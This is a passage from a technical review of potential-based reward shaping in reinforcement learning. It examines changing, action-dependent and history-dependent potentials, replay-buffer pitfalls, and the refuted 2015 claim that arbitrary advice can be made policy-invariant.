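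Zou and colleagues learn a potential from a family of related tasks, such as many different mazes. The tasks must share a state space but can have different actions. Their neural network has separate outputs for the value of a state and for the advantage of each action, which is how much worse that action is than the best one. For each sampled task, the program copies the shared network and takes one learning step on the copy. It then moves the shared network towards the adapted copies, so that it can adapt quickly to a new task. A designer can use the shared network's state values as a fixed potential, and the 1999 theorem then applies directly. The network can also keep adapting its values while the agent solves the new task, but then the potential changes during training.

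In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set the potential to η times the agent's current estimate of the state's value, where η is a number the designer chooses. This method needs neither a simplified task nor related tasks, and it changes only one line of code in a standard learning program. But the agent now learns its value estimate from rewards that partly depend on that estimate.

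All these methods have to set the potential of terminal states to zero explicitly, because nothing in a neural network's training makes its output zero for those states.

### The pairing rule

Let Φ_n be the version of the potential in force at step n. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the optimal policies stay the same if the shaping reward for the step from state s_n to state s_(n+1) is

γΦ_(n+1)(s_(n+1)) − Φ_n(s_n).

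The arrival term uses the potential as it stands when the agent reaches a state, and the next step's departure term must use that same version. The terms then cancel as they do for a fixed potential, and every policy's return falls by the initial potential of the first state. The conditions on bounds and endings still apply.

The proof does not require the potential to converge. A 2004 doctoral thesis by Laud had argued that the agent cannot converge until the potential does, and most designers of automatic potentials had worked on that assumption. Devlin and Kudenko tested potentials that never converge, using a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. Every time it entered a state, the program drew a new random potential for that state between 0 and 50. In a second version, the program drew the potential between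 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which tended to pull the agent away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, both kinds of shaped agent learned the 41-step route, but they took longer than the unshaped agents.

The agents in the maze kept a table with one value for each state and action, and they could not see the current potential. The resulting errors averaged out because each draw of the potential was independent of the action that led to the state. Errors from a learned potential may not average out as easily, because its values change in response to the agent's behavior and may drift in one direction for a long time.

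With several learning agents, the guarantee is weaker. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. In Devlin and Kudenko's experiments with a two-agent game, unshaped agents reached the best outcome, worth 10, less than 10 per cent of the time. Agents with random potentials reached it more often, and otherwise settled on a safe outcome worth 5. They never settled on policies that led to the penalty for failing to coordinate, even when the potentials were biased towards that penalty.

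For agents that choose by comparing action values, shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to starting the critic's estimates at that potential. Devlin and Kudenko prove that no choice of starting estimates reproduces a changing potential, because later revisions aren't known at the start. A designer can therefore revise the potential late in training to redirect exploration using new information.

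### What the wrong pairing leaves behind

A natural way to write shaping code is a function that takes two states and returns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), using the current potential for both terms. The program calls the function, updates the potential, and calls the function again on the next step. The reward for step n is then γΦ_n(s_(n+1)) − Φ_n(s_n), which exceeds the correct one by

γ[Φ_n(s_(n+1)) − Φ_(n+1)(s_(n+1))].

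The bracket is the old potential of the arrival state minus its new one, so the agent gets extra reward for entering a state whose potential is about to fall and a penalty for entering one whose potential is about to rise.

In the waiting example, suppose the program revises the state's potential from 1.5 to 0 after the first step. With the wrong pairing, the first wait earns 0.9 × 1.5 − 1.5 = −0.15, and finishing on the next step earns the full 1 because the potential subtracted is now 0. With the right pairing, the first wait earns 0.9 × 0 − 1.5 = −1.5.

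| Behaviour | Base return | Both terms from one version | Correct pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wait one step, then finish | 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| Wait two steps, then finish | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.69 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | −0.15 | −1.5 |

The correct pairing subtracts 1.5 from every base return. The wrong pairing gives an extra 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 to an agent that is still in the state when the potential changes, so waiting exactly one step becomes the best policy.

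Small revisions to the potential can also be enough to make waiting worthwhile. An agent that waits one more step loses 1 − γ of the goal's reward, but if the potential falls by δ, the agent gains γδ. With γ = 0.99, waiting is better whenever the potential falls by more than about 0.0101 per step, for as long as the fall lasts.

In tasks with sparse rewards, the error often has the opposite sign. Once the agent finds a route to the goal, a critic that starts at zero raises its estimates along that route. If those estimates are the potential, the wrong pairing penalises the agent for entering the states it has just found to be promising.

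The effect of revising the potential during training depends on how regularly the revisions occur. A single revision in a long training run adds one misleading reward, which later experience can outweigh. If the program revises the potential at the same point in every episode, the critic's value estimates come to include the extra reward, and the agent can take it into account when choosing actions.

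Phasing out a fixed shaping reward can cause the same error. Bahrpeyma points out that multiplying the whole shaping reward by a declining weight w_n breaks the pairing, and that the correct form is γw_(n+1)Φ(s′) − w_nΦ(s). Switching the weight from 1 to 0 after the first step of the waiting example produces the rewards in the third column of the table. Lowering the weight evenly over a million steps changes the potential by 0.0000015 per step, far too little to make waiting worthwhile.

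To fix this, the program can save the potential it computes on arriving in a state and subtract that saved value on the next step, instead of calling the potential function again for that state. Alternatively, it can update the potential only between episodes. Each episode then uses a single version, so the simple two-state function is correct.

### Rewards in a replay buffer

Saving the arrival potential is enough for an agent that learns only from its latest experience. Many agents also learn from a replay buffer, which may hold transitions collected under hundreds of versions of the potential. The program can keep the old shaping rewards as first computed, recompute one of their two terms, or recompute both under the current potential.

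Keeping the stored rewards preserves the cancellation along each original trajectory if the program paired the potentials correctly when it computed them. But the critic samples individual transitions, not whole trajectories, and two actions in the same state may have rewards computed from different versions of the potential.

Suppose the agent in the waiting example finished while the potential was 1.5, and the program stored a reward of −0.5. The program then lowered the potential to 0, the agent waited, and the program stored a reward of 0. Both rewards were correct when stored, but a critic that learns from these two transitions values finishing at −0.5 and waiting at 0, so it ranks waiting forever above finishing. The ranking reverses only after the agent finishes again and the critic learns from the new reward of 1. If the potential stops changing, the error disappears once new transitions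 have replaced the old ones.

Recomputing only one term is worse, as when a program stores Φ(s) with each transition but takes Φ(s′) from the current network. Suppose the potential was 0 when the agent waited and has since risen to 1.5. The replayed reward for waiting is then 0.9 × 1.5 − 0 = 1.35. A critic that repeatedly learns from this transition values waiting forever at 1.35/(1 − 0.9) = 13.5, compared with 1 for finishing. The error equals the rise in Φ(s) since the program stored the transition, so the agent earns a bonus for transitions from any state whose potential has risen. Taking the two terms from different copies of the network causes a similar mismatch.

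If the program recomputes both terms under the current potential, finishing earns −0.5 and waiting earns −0.15, as in the original waiting example, and finishing is correctly worth more. Every reward in the batch then comes from a single fixed potential, so the 1999 theorem applies to the problem the batch represents. Zou and colleagues do this when they adapt their potential to a new task, and so do Adamczyk and colleagues. Each revision of the potential changes the rewards again and gives the agent a new problem with the same optimal policies.

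Bahrpeyma separates three properties that are easy to confuse in this setting, and the table applies them to the three practices.

| Practice | Do the potentials cancel? | Does the buffer keep the reward the agent received? | Does the critic have a stable target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the stored reward | Yes, along the original trajectory | Yes | No, the batch mixes versions |
| Recompute one term | No | No | No |
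| Recompute both terms | Yes, within each version | No | Only until the next revision |

Keeping the stored reward satisfies conditions 1 and 2 but fails condition 5, because the critic's input does not identify which version of the potential produced each reward. Recomputing only one term breaks condition 2. Recomputing both terms satisfies all five conditions until the potential is next updated, if the potential depends only on the state and is zero at the end of the episode.

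Bahrpeyma's preprint argues for these conclusions but does not test them, and he found no controlled study that compares the practices. He suggests a compromise, which is to hold the potential fixed for a long period and empty the buffer at each revision, although this discards data. The target network, a lagging copy of the critic that supplies the estimate for the next state, should then update on the same schedule. An agent that adds up several real rewards before it bootstraps must also avoid combining rewards from different versions of the potential. His distinction between recomputing one term and recomputing both also matters for a vision-language method, covered in a later section, that relabels its buffer.

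### A guarantee over a state that includes the learner

When the potential depends on the critic, a designer can keep the policy invariance guarantee by treating the critic's parameters as part of the state. Bahrpeyma warns, however, that the guarantee then applies to the problem with this larger state, not to the original task.

In the waiting example, the reward for waiting is −0.15 before the revision, −1.5 on the step when the potential drops from 1.5 to 0, and 0 afterwards. Waiting in the same environment state can therefore earn different rewards, so the environment's states alone don't define a single shaped task whose optimal policies we could compare with those of the base task.

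The enlarged problem has well-defined rewards, but the agent is not set up to solve it. Its critic's input includes the position of the robot or the screen of the game, but not the millions of parameters that determine the potential. The critic therefore averages over versions of the potential, which is how the stored rewards of −0.5 and 0 made waiting look better. Giving the critic its own parameters as input would hardly help, because the standard convergence proof for Q-learning, which Devlin and Kudenko cite, requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. A learner rarely returns to exactly the same parameters, so it would visit most enlarged states only once.

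Forbes and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by stating their result for the return within an episode. Their potentials may depend on every trajectory from training. Earlier trajectories are fixed when a new episode starts, so the potential's dependence on them is the same for every policy the agent might then follow. Whether a critic finds the optimal policies is a separate question. Forbes and colleagues note elsewhere that when rewards change over time, one cannot expect a value function with no time input to converge.

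(Potentials that represent advice about particular actions have a further problem, which the next section explains.)

### Whether the learner converges

If the program recomputes both terms, each version of the problem has the right optimal policies, so the remaining risk is that the critic's estimates never catch up with the changing potential. When the potential in the waiting example falls from 1.5 to 0, the correct value of finishing changes from −0.5 to 1, and the correct value of waiting changes from −0.6 to 0.9. Finishing is still better, but the critic has to relearn both values. If it updates waiting first, the new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45, which is higher than the outdated −0.5 for finishing. The agent then prefers waiting until the critic updates its estimate for finishing too.

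Adamczyk and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on convergence, because their potential changes with every update of the critic. They note that the 2012 theorem covers a potential that changes between environment steps, whereas theirs changes between training updates, so they prove convergence separately. They also show that no fixed potential would produce the same sequence of updates.

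Their proof covers a critic that stores its estimates in a table and replaces each one with its target at every update. Such an update brings any two sets of estimates closer together if |η| + γ|1 + η| is below 1, which holds for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Repeated updates then converge to a single limit. If V_0 is a state's optimal value in the base task, its value estimate converges to V_0/(1 + η) and its potential to ηV_0/(1 + η). (The theorem gives V_0/(1 + η) for the potential too, but this is a misprint, since the proof derives ηV_0/(1 + η).) All action values in a state shift by the same amount, so the learned policy is optimal in the base task.

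The proven range for η is narrow at common discount factors. Its upper limit is about 0.053 when γ = 0.9 and about 0.005 when γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a positive η within the range gives a potential of at most half a per cent of the state's optimal value, which offers the agent very little guidance. The best η in the experiments on Atari video games, which also used γ = 0.99, was about 2, roughly 400 times the limit.

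A second result in the paper suggests why larger values of η can work. For a critic that estimates state values in small steps, shaping with η is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. The learning rate is the fraction of the distance to its target that the critic moves at each update. With η = 2 the effective learning rate is three times the nominal one, so a critic that already moves all the way to its target will overshoot.

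In the waiting example with η = 2 and γ = 0.9, suppose both estimates start at zero and the critic fully replaces them at each update. The estimates for (finishing, waiting) become (1, 0), (−1, 0.7), (−0.4, 0.49), (0.02, 0.343), and (0.314, 0.240). The agent prefers to finish, then to wait for three updates, then to finish again, and the estimates never settle. If the critic moves only a tenth of the way each time, the estimates approach 0.333 and 0.233 smoothly, and finishing is always ahead. This limit agrees with the formulas above, even though η is far outside the proven range.

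The equivalence holds only approximately for the Atari agents. They learn action values with a neural network, and for that case Adamczyk and colleagues derive an extra term that penalises large differences between the action values and the state's value. The derivation also assumes that the learning step treats the potential as a constant.

In a small tabular test on a 7 × 7 grid with γ = 0.8, the proven limit on η was 0.11. Learning kept getting faster until η was about three times that limit, where it needed roughly 20 per cent fewer updates than without shaping. At much larger values, increasing η no longer improved the estimates.

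The Atari experiment covered 40 games, with five runs of 10 million steps for each of seven values of η, including zero. With the best setting, the median score across games rose from about 45 to 60 per cent of human performance. When the researchers picked the best non-zero η for each game, 21 games improved by more than 10 per cent and 6 got worse. Those per-game counts are probably too favourable, because picking the best of six settings after seeing the scores would show some improvement even if shaping had no effect. The median is less affected by this problem because it uses one setting for all the games. Higher scores after a fixed number of steps are evidence of faster learning, but they don't show that the optimal policies are unchanged.

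Bahrpeyma gives the usual advice for stabilising such systems, which is to take the potential from the target network and revise it less often than the critic, though he labels these as design suggestions. Adamczyk and colleagues also expected the slower network to work better, but in their experiments performance improved drastically when they computed the potential from the current, rapidly changing network instead.

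## What happens when the potential depends on the agent's action?

A demonstration records the action an expert took in each situation, and advice usually also recommends an action for a situation, such as turning left at a junction. A potential that depends only on the state can reward the agent for reaching the places an expert visits, but it cannot favor left over right while the agent is still at the junction. Designers who work from demonstrations or advice therefore often make the potential depend on the action too, written Φ(s, a). This breaks condition 4 of the checklist, because the starting potential is no longer fixed before the agent chooses an action. The designer can correct for this by changing how the agent picks its actions, but getting everything else about the shaping reward right is not enough.

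### Why the advised action loses

With an action-dependent potential, the shaping reward for taking action a in state s, arriving in s′ and taking a′ there is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The terms still cancel along a trajectory, so if the final potential is zero,

shaped value of a in s = true value of a in s − Φ(s, a).

A state potential subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, whereas an action-dependent potential subtracts the most from the actions it favours. Suppose turning left is truly worth 1 and turning right 0.8, and the potential correctly favours left, with 0.5 for left and 0 for right. The shaped values are then 0.5 for left and 0.8 for right, so an agent that picks the action with the higher shaped value turns right.

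The ranking flips whenever the better action's potential exceeds the other's by more than its true value does. Wrong advice does less damage here than good advice. If turning right has the potential of 0.5, the shaped values are 1 for left and 0.3 for right, and the agent still turns left. If each action's potential equals its true value, which is the best possible advice, both shaped values are zero and the agent cannot tell which action is better.

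In the waiting example, let the advice favour finishing, with a potential of 0.5 for finishing and 0 for waiting.

| Behaviour | Base return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wait one step, then finish | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait two steps, then finish | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 0 |

The deduction of 0.5 applies only if the agent finishes on its first move, so waiting one step and then finishing looks best. But after waiting, the agent faces the same comparison and puts off finishing again. If it always waits, waiting is worth nothing and finishing looks better, so no fixed choice is stable. The two actions look equally good only when the agent finishes with probability 1/9 at each step, which gives a base return of about 0.56, compared with 1 for finishing at once.

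### Adding the potential back

*Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) introduced both action-dependent potentials and the remedy, which is for the agent to choose the action with the highest sum of shaped value and potential. In the junction example, this sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for left and 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 for right, which recovers the true values. Bahrpeyma makes the strong claim that such advice must modify action selection rather than the reward to remain sound.

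A short calculation shows what the remedy amounts to. Let Q′ be the shaped critic's estimate, and let P = Q′ + Φ be the sum that the agent compares. If the critic bootstraps from the action the agent takes next, it moves Q′(s, a) towards

r + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) + γQ′(s′, a′).

Adding Φ(s, a) to both the estimate and its target shows that P(s, a) moves towards r + γP(s′, a′). An agent without shaping makes the same update, except that here P starts at Φ instead of zero. Fixed advice with the correction is therefore equivalent to initializing the critic's estimates to the advice. The agent tries the recommended action first and stops following the recommendation if experience shows it was wrong.

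This equivalence assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action. With a neural network, adding the potential back gives the right answer only if the network has learned the true value minus Φ, including every sharp peak in Φ. If a demonstrated action has a potential of 10 and the network learns the subtracted potential with an error of 5 per cent, the corrected value is off by 0.5, which is more than the difference between left and right in the example. Large potentials therefore make the correction less reliable even when the code is correct.

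The agent also needs the potential after training. If a designer trains with the correction but deploys the critic alone, the values are again 0.5 and 0.8, and the agent turns right.

### Agents that learn a policy directly

Many agents never compare action values. A policy-gradient agent raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected, so there is no comparison into which a designer could insert the potential. The best policy may also be random, for instance when two states look identical to the agent but call for different actions. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) therefore moves the correction into the learning update.

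This does not help REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. REINFORCE waits until the end of the episode and learns from the full return, which shaping changes by the two boundary terms. Removing those terms leaves exactly the base return, so the agent learns as if it had received no advice.

The correction can work in an actor-critic agent, where the actor, the part that holds the policy, learns from the critic's estimates instead of from full returns. Xiao and colleagues train the critic on the shaped reward but add Φ(s, a) to the signal that updates the actor. Once the critic is accurate, its estimate for the next state is too low by the average potential there. The remaining term γΦ(s′, a′) makes up for this on average, so the actor's updates point in the right direction for the base task. Until then, the advice still influences learning. Their convergence theorem assumes a critic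 that is linear in its features and learns faster than the actor, and it bounds the remaining error by how far the critic is from the true shaped values.

Adding Φ(s, a) in the corrected update removes the advice about action a from the update for a, but leaves the advice about the next action. As a side effect, early in training, advice to turn left at a junction makes the agent more likely to repeat the action that led to the junction when it then turned left, but does not directly encourage turning left.

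The 2003 work also contains a second form, look-back advice, whose shaping reward is

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous state, previous action)/γ.

The subtracted term now depends on the previous action, which the agent has already taken, so condition 4 holds. Xiao and colleagues prove that this term does not affect the actor's average update, and apply no correction.

One experiment compared action advice with a state potential in a continuous version of mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The action advice was to push in the direction the car is already moving. The state potential was the car's horizontal position, which penalises the necessary swing away from the goal.

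| Shaping | Trials in which the car learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| State potential | 20% |
| Action-dependent, with correction | 40% |
| Look-back | 100% |

Each figure comes from ten trials, so 10 and 20 per cent differ by one trial. On a 10 × 10 grid with a row of puddles to jump over, the agent with look-back advice converged in about 25 episodes, compared with 125 without advice. The agent with the corrected action-dependent form improved faster at first but took about as long to converge as the agent without advice. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the corrected form may make a good action look bad because the agent's next action is still poor.

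The strong results for look-back advice do not establish that it is safe. It is ordinary difference-form shaping with a potential equal to Φ of the previous state and action, divided by γ. The critic therefore needs the previous action as an input, as condition 5 requires, but in this algorithm its only input is the state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two actions lead to the same next state, the advised one with Φ = 0.9 and the other with Φ = 0. Once the agent has settled on the advised action, the critic learns to lower the next state's value by 0.9/0.9 = 1. The advised action then earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 from shaping, and the other action earns −0.9 when tried. The agent stays with the advised action even if the other one is better by 0.5.

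Look-back advice also leaves the last action's potential in the return. Each step subtracts the previous action's potential, but no step follows the last action. The designer has to add a final deduction, which the printed algorithm lacks. In mountain car the leftover is at most 1, against a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, so it probably made no difference. In a task with two exits and a reward of 1, it could determine which exit the agent takes.

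All the advice in these tests was helpful, so faster learning of the right policy and a bias towards the advised one would produce the same curves, and the tests can't distinguish them.

In *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022) extended the method to several agents that learn together. Each agent's potential may depend on the actions of all the agents. During training, a separate critic for each agent receives all agents' observations and actions, and each actor's update adds that agent's potential back. They argue that, under assumptions like those of the earlier theorem, the learned policies are locally optimal in the original game, meaning that small changes to a policy do not improve it. In three simulated tasks with sparse rewards, the agents learned faster with this shaping than without it.

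### Potentials built from demonstrations

The algebra makes it possible to sort the usual demonstration-based potentials by their inputs.

The most direct way to construct such a potential is to measure similarity to demonstrations, as Brys and colleagues did in 2015. An action has a high potential if a demonstrator took the same action in a similar state. If the demonstrator turned left in the most similar state, left might get a potential of 0.9 and right 0. This potential depends on the action by design, so the agent needs the correction. Without it, the agent learns to avoid what the demonstrator did, and the closer the match, the stronger the avoidance.

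Suay and colleagues (2016) took potentials from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The recovered reward may depend on the state alone or on both the state and the action. If it depends on the state alone and the designer uses it as a fixed potential, the 1999 theorem applies directly. A recovered reward is an odd potential, though, because a potential is meant to describe how promising the future is, and a reward describes only how good a single step is. The designer can instead use values computed from the recovered reward, and state values again need no correction.

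Wu and colleagues took another approach, training a generative model to learn which data are likely in the demonstrations. Modelling only the demonstrated states gives a state potential, while modelling states and actions together gives an action-dependent one. These potentials are often used with agents whose actions are continuous, such as motor forces. Such an agent can't list its actions and compare them, so its policy network must learn to maximise the critic's estimate plus the potential. If the potential is the logarithm of a probability, it has no lower bound and can become hugely negative far from the demonstrations. The designer has to cut it off at some level, both to satisfy the theorem's bound and to give the critic a deduction it can learn.

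| Potential | Inputs | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to demonstrated states | State | Nothing beyond the usual conditions |
| Similarity to demonstrated state-action pairs | State and action | Potential added back in action selection |
| State value under a recovered reward | State | Nothing beyond the usual conditions |
| Recovered reward for actions | State and action | Potential added back in action selection |
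| Generative model of states and actions | State and action | Added back, and bounded |

A state potential can still capture some information about the demonstrator's actions through the states they lead to. If the demonstrator turns left into a corridor, the agent earns shaping reward for entering that corridor. But the potential cannot distinguish between two actions that lead to the same state, such as a gentle and a violent push.

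### Making the shaping reward match the advice

Even with the correction, an action-dependent potential is an awkward way to express advice. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and assigns it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the encouragement disappears. With γ = 0.9 it is −0.1, which slightly punishes the agent for following the advice.

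The expert would rather state the reward directly, such as 1 for one action and 0 for another. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to allow this while keeping policy invariance. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, trains a second critic on the negative of the expert's reward, −A(s, a), and uses that critic's current estimates as the potential. The potential changes at every step, so the shaping reward follows the pairing rule for changing potentials.

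The minus sign makes the shaping reward come out as the advice. A second critic that has finished learning satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γ × (average Φ(s′, a′)),

and rearranging this gives

γ × (average Φ(s′, a′)) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a).

The left side is the average shaping reward for taking action a, so the agent receives the expert's reward on average, in difference form.

Harutyunyan and colleagues knew about the correction for action-dependent potentials. They summed the shaping rewards from the first step of training and found that the total is minus the initial potential, Φ_0(s, a), so they concluded that the agent should add back Φ_0. If the second critic starts at zero, there is nothing to add, and the agent can choose the action with the highest shaped value. The agent could then use any advice without changing the optimal policies.

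The two halves of the argument cannot both be right. An agent that receives A on average and chooses actions by its shaped values is solving the task with A added as a bonus. Because the advice is arbitrary, A could be the bonus that made the bicycle agent ride in circles. The 1999 paper showed that only bonuses in the difference form preserve the optimal policy in every environment, and learning a potential that reproduces A doesn't change what the agent maximises.

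### The error in the proof

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. Harutyunyan is one of the authors. An agent that chooses an action at step t compares returns from step t onwards, and the potential that telescoping leaves in those returns is the one in force at step t. The correct relation is therefore

shaped value = true value − Φ_t(s, a),

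with the current potential and not the initial one. The 2015 derivation holds only for the first state and action that the agent ever visits. The potential starts at zero there, but it moves away from zero as soon as the second critic begins to learn.

The same mistake would be harmless with a state potential. The current potential Φ_t(s) also differs from Φ_0(s), but it is the same for every action in the state, so it cannot change how the actions rank. This is why the 2012 theorem on changing potentials still holds, and why extending it to actions seemed natural.

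Once the second critic has converged, Φ_t equals minus the discounted sum of the expert's advice reward that the agent expects to collect. The shaped value is the true value minus Φ_t, so it equals the true value plus that sum, which is exactly what an agent trained on the raw bonus would learn. Harutyunyan and colleagues also required the second critic to learn much faster than the main one, so that the potential would capture the advice. The main critic therefore spends most of its training on something close to the raw bonus.

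### Why the first experiments missed it

The 2015 experiments used only helpful advice. Because the second critic learns from −A, the potential of an advised action is negative, and subtracting it raises the action's shaped value. The uncorrected agent is therefore biased towards the advice, whereas an ordinary action-dependent potential would bias it away from the advice. Good advice makes this bias point in the right direction, so only experiments with misleading advice could have shown that it was permanent.

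One of the experiments nonetheless seemed to test safety. In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the expert gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received this reward directly got worse over time, because it could collect the reward without reaching the goal. The agent with the learned potential headed for the goal and learned faster than an unshaped agent, over 50 runs of 100 episodes.

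A calculation with the paper's settings (γ = 0.99, and a second critic that moves a tenth of the way to its target at each update) suggests why the agent didn't fall into the trap. Suppose the agent repeatedly pushes right against the right-hand wall. The raw bonus is 1 for each push. With the learned potential, which starts at zero, the shaping reward for the first push is −0.099, because the potential falls between the agent's departure from the cell and its arrival back there. The shaping reward stays negative for roughly the first 95 pushes in the same cell, then turns positive and climbs towards 1 over thousands more. A hundred episodes may well have been too few for the agent to learn that the loop is rewarding.

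The other experiment was cart-pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The advice gave a reward of 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leans. Learned potentials did best, balancing the pole for an average of 9,982 out of 10,000 steps at the end of training, against 5,115 for the unshaped agent. But the raw bonus reached 9,511, since an agent has to keep the pole up to go on collecting it. Harutyunyan and colleagues noted that the raw bonus would still make some optimal policies suboptimal, because an agent earns no advice reward while the pole is perfectly upright.

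The discount factor was tuned separately for each method, and the best value for the learned potential was 0.4. At that value, the penalty for a fall ten steps ahead shrinks to about a ten-thousandth of its size. An agent that discounts the future this heavily and still stays balanced for thousands of steps is probably relying on the advice itself, which happens to be a good rule for balancing poles.

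A simpler variant in the same experiment used the advice itself as a fixed action-dependent potential. It balanced the pole for 8,618 steps with γ = 0.99 but only 80 steps with γ = 0.8. It is unclear from the paper whether this agent added the potential back. If it did not, the algebra predicts the collapse, because the deduction of 0.1 applies to the push that saves the pole, and heavier discounting gives less weight to the pole's later fall.

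### The test with misleading advice

Behboudian and colleagues built a minimal task to show the problem, a 2 × 2 grid in which reaching the goal earned 1 and every other move earned 0. The discount factor was 0.3, and episodes lasted at most 100 steps. The misleading expert gave 1 for every move away from the goal.

From a cell next to the goal, finishing is worth 1. Stepping away earns 1 from the expert's advice and stepping back earns nothing, so shuttling this way forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10. An agent that maximises base reward plus raw advice should therefore never finish, even though the optimal policy for the base task is to finish at once.

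The results are averages over 50 runs, with the best learning rates chosen for each method separately. The agent with the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy. To check whether it had stopped exploring too early, the experiment was repeated with exploration rates (the share of moves the agent makes at random) that started at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 and fell to zero. The method failed each time. An agent that added back the current potential did reach the optimal policy.

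They then gave the expert good advice, with a reward for every move towards the goal. The corrected agent still found the optimal policy but learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

| Method | Misleading advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 method, no correction | Stays suboptimal | Learns faster than without advice in the larger grid and cart-pole |
| Current potential added back | Reaches the optimal policy | Reaches it, but more slowly than without advice in the 2 × 2 grid |

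The slowdown surprised Behboudian and colleagues, who traced it to a lag. The agent adds back the latest potential, while its critic has learned from older ones. With a fixed potential, the sum P from earlier is updated exactly as an unshaped critic would be. When the potential changes, each revision of Φ also alters P directly, and for an advised action every revision lowers Φ.

Suppose both turns at the junction end the episode, the reward is 1 for left and 0.8 for right, and the expert gives an extra 0.5 for left. All estimates start at zero. At each update, the main critic moves a fifth of the way to its target and the second critic moves all the way. After one left turn, the shaped estimate for left is 0.2 and its potential is −0.5. The corrected agent adds the two, compares −0.3 for left with 0 for right, and turns right. An unshaped agent would compare 0.2 with 0 and turn left again,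 so the advice has moved the corrected agent away from the action the expert recommended. The corrected agent needs two more left turns, which it will make only by exploring, before its sum for left rises above zero.

A designer could avoid the lag by starting the second critic at a sensible estimate instead of zero and keeping it fixed. But this is the fixed potential from 2003, and it brings back the original difficulty of expressing the advice in that form. Behboudian and colleagues instead dropped the shaping reward and let the advice bias the agent's choices for a limited time. The section on converting bonuses describes this method.

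The 2 × 2 grid is a very small test, and the finding that the correction slows learning rests on few tasks. But one failure, even on a small grid, is enough to refute the claim that any advice is safe, and the derivation explains the failure.

### Which methods have the same flaw

The flaw in the 2015 proof affects any method that learns an action-dependent potential alongside the critic, starts it at zero, and lets the agent choose actions by shaped values alone, wherever the advice comes from. For example, if a designer recovers a reward from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning and then applies the 2015 conversion to it, the agent maximises the base reward plus the recovered one. If the demonstrations were good, the agent will probably learn quickly, and its training curves will look normal.

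The methods of Xiao and colleagues do not have this flaw, because their potentials are fixed in advance and the main version adds them back in the actor's update. But their 2022 paper, published two years after the refutation, still lists a method that turns a given reward function into potential-based advice among earlier work, without mentioning a problem. Later papers can therefore repeat the claim even when their own algorithms don't rely on it.

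The flaw is easiest to find in the line of code where the agent picks its action. If the potential takes the action as an input and that line uses only the critic's output, the policy invariance guarantee does not hold, whatever the potential's initial value. In an actor-critic agent, the line to check is the actor's update. An experiment can confirm the problem only if the advice is deliberately wrong and the run is long enough for the learned potential to converge.

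## What happens when the potential depends on history?

The current state does not always show how much of a task the agent has completed. A robot in a doorway may or may not have visited the room it had to inspect, and two players can stand on the same ladder when only one of them followed the instruction "go left". To reward such progress, a designer can make the potential depend on the history, h, the sequence of states and actions so far. The potentials still cancel, but a critic that does not see the history can rank actions wrongly.

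The potential terms cancel because the history is already fixed when the agent chooses its next action. The potential that shaping subtracts, Φ(h_t), is the same for every action, so condition 4 holds. The arrival potential, Φ(h_(t+1)), does depend on the action, but the next step subtracts the same number. In the waiting example, suppose the potential is 1.5 until the agent has waited once and 0 afterwards. Finishing now gives a return of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Waiting once and then finishing gives −1.5 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.6. Both are 1.5 below their base returns of 1 and 0.9.

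This argument applies only to potentials that depend on the past. A potential that depended on what the agent does later would again vary with the action, so Forbes and colleagues assume that the rewards they convert are "future-agnostic".

### Subgoals and beliefs

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proved policy invariance for potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. They wanted people with no skill in controlling robots to be able to help an agent by naming a few states on the way to the goal. Their potential is a constant η times the number of these subgoals the agent has reached.

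Giving a high potential only to the subgoal states worked poorly in Okudo and Yamada's tests. The shaping formula may explain this, since the agent loses on leaving a subgoal what it gained on arriving, so the states beyond the subgoal look no better than the states before it. When the potential counts subgoals instead, the agent keeps the gain. Okudo and Yamada report that their method learned faster than an unshaped agent and the other subgoal methods, including one with random subgoals, on a grid of four rooms, a pinball task and a robotic pick-and-place task.

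Their proof sums rewards over an infinite horizon, so it includes no final potential. In an episodic task, the final potential has to be zero, and the printed algorithm has no step that sets it to zero. With γ = 1 and η = 0.2, a route past two subgoals would end with 0.4 of shaping reward and a route past one with 0.2. The subgoal count would then act as a milestone bonus, with the risks described earlier.

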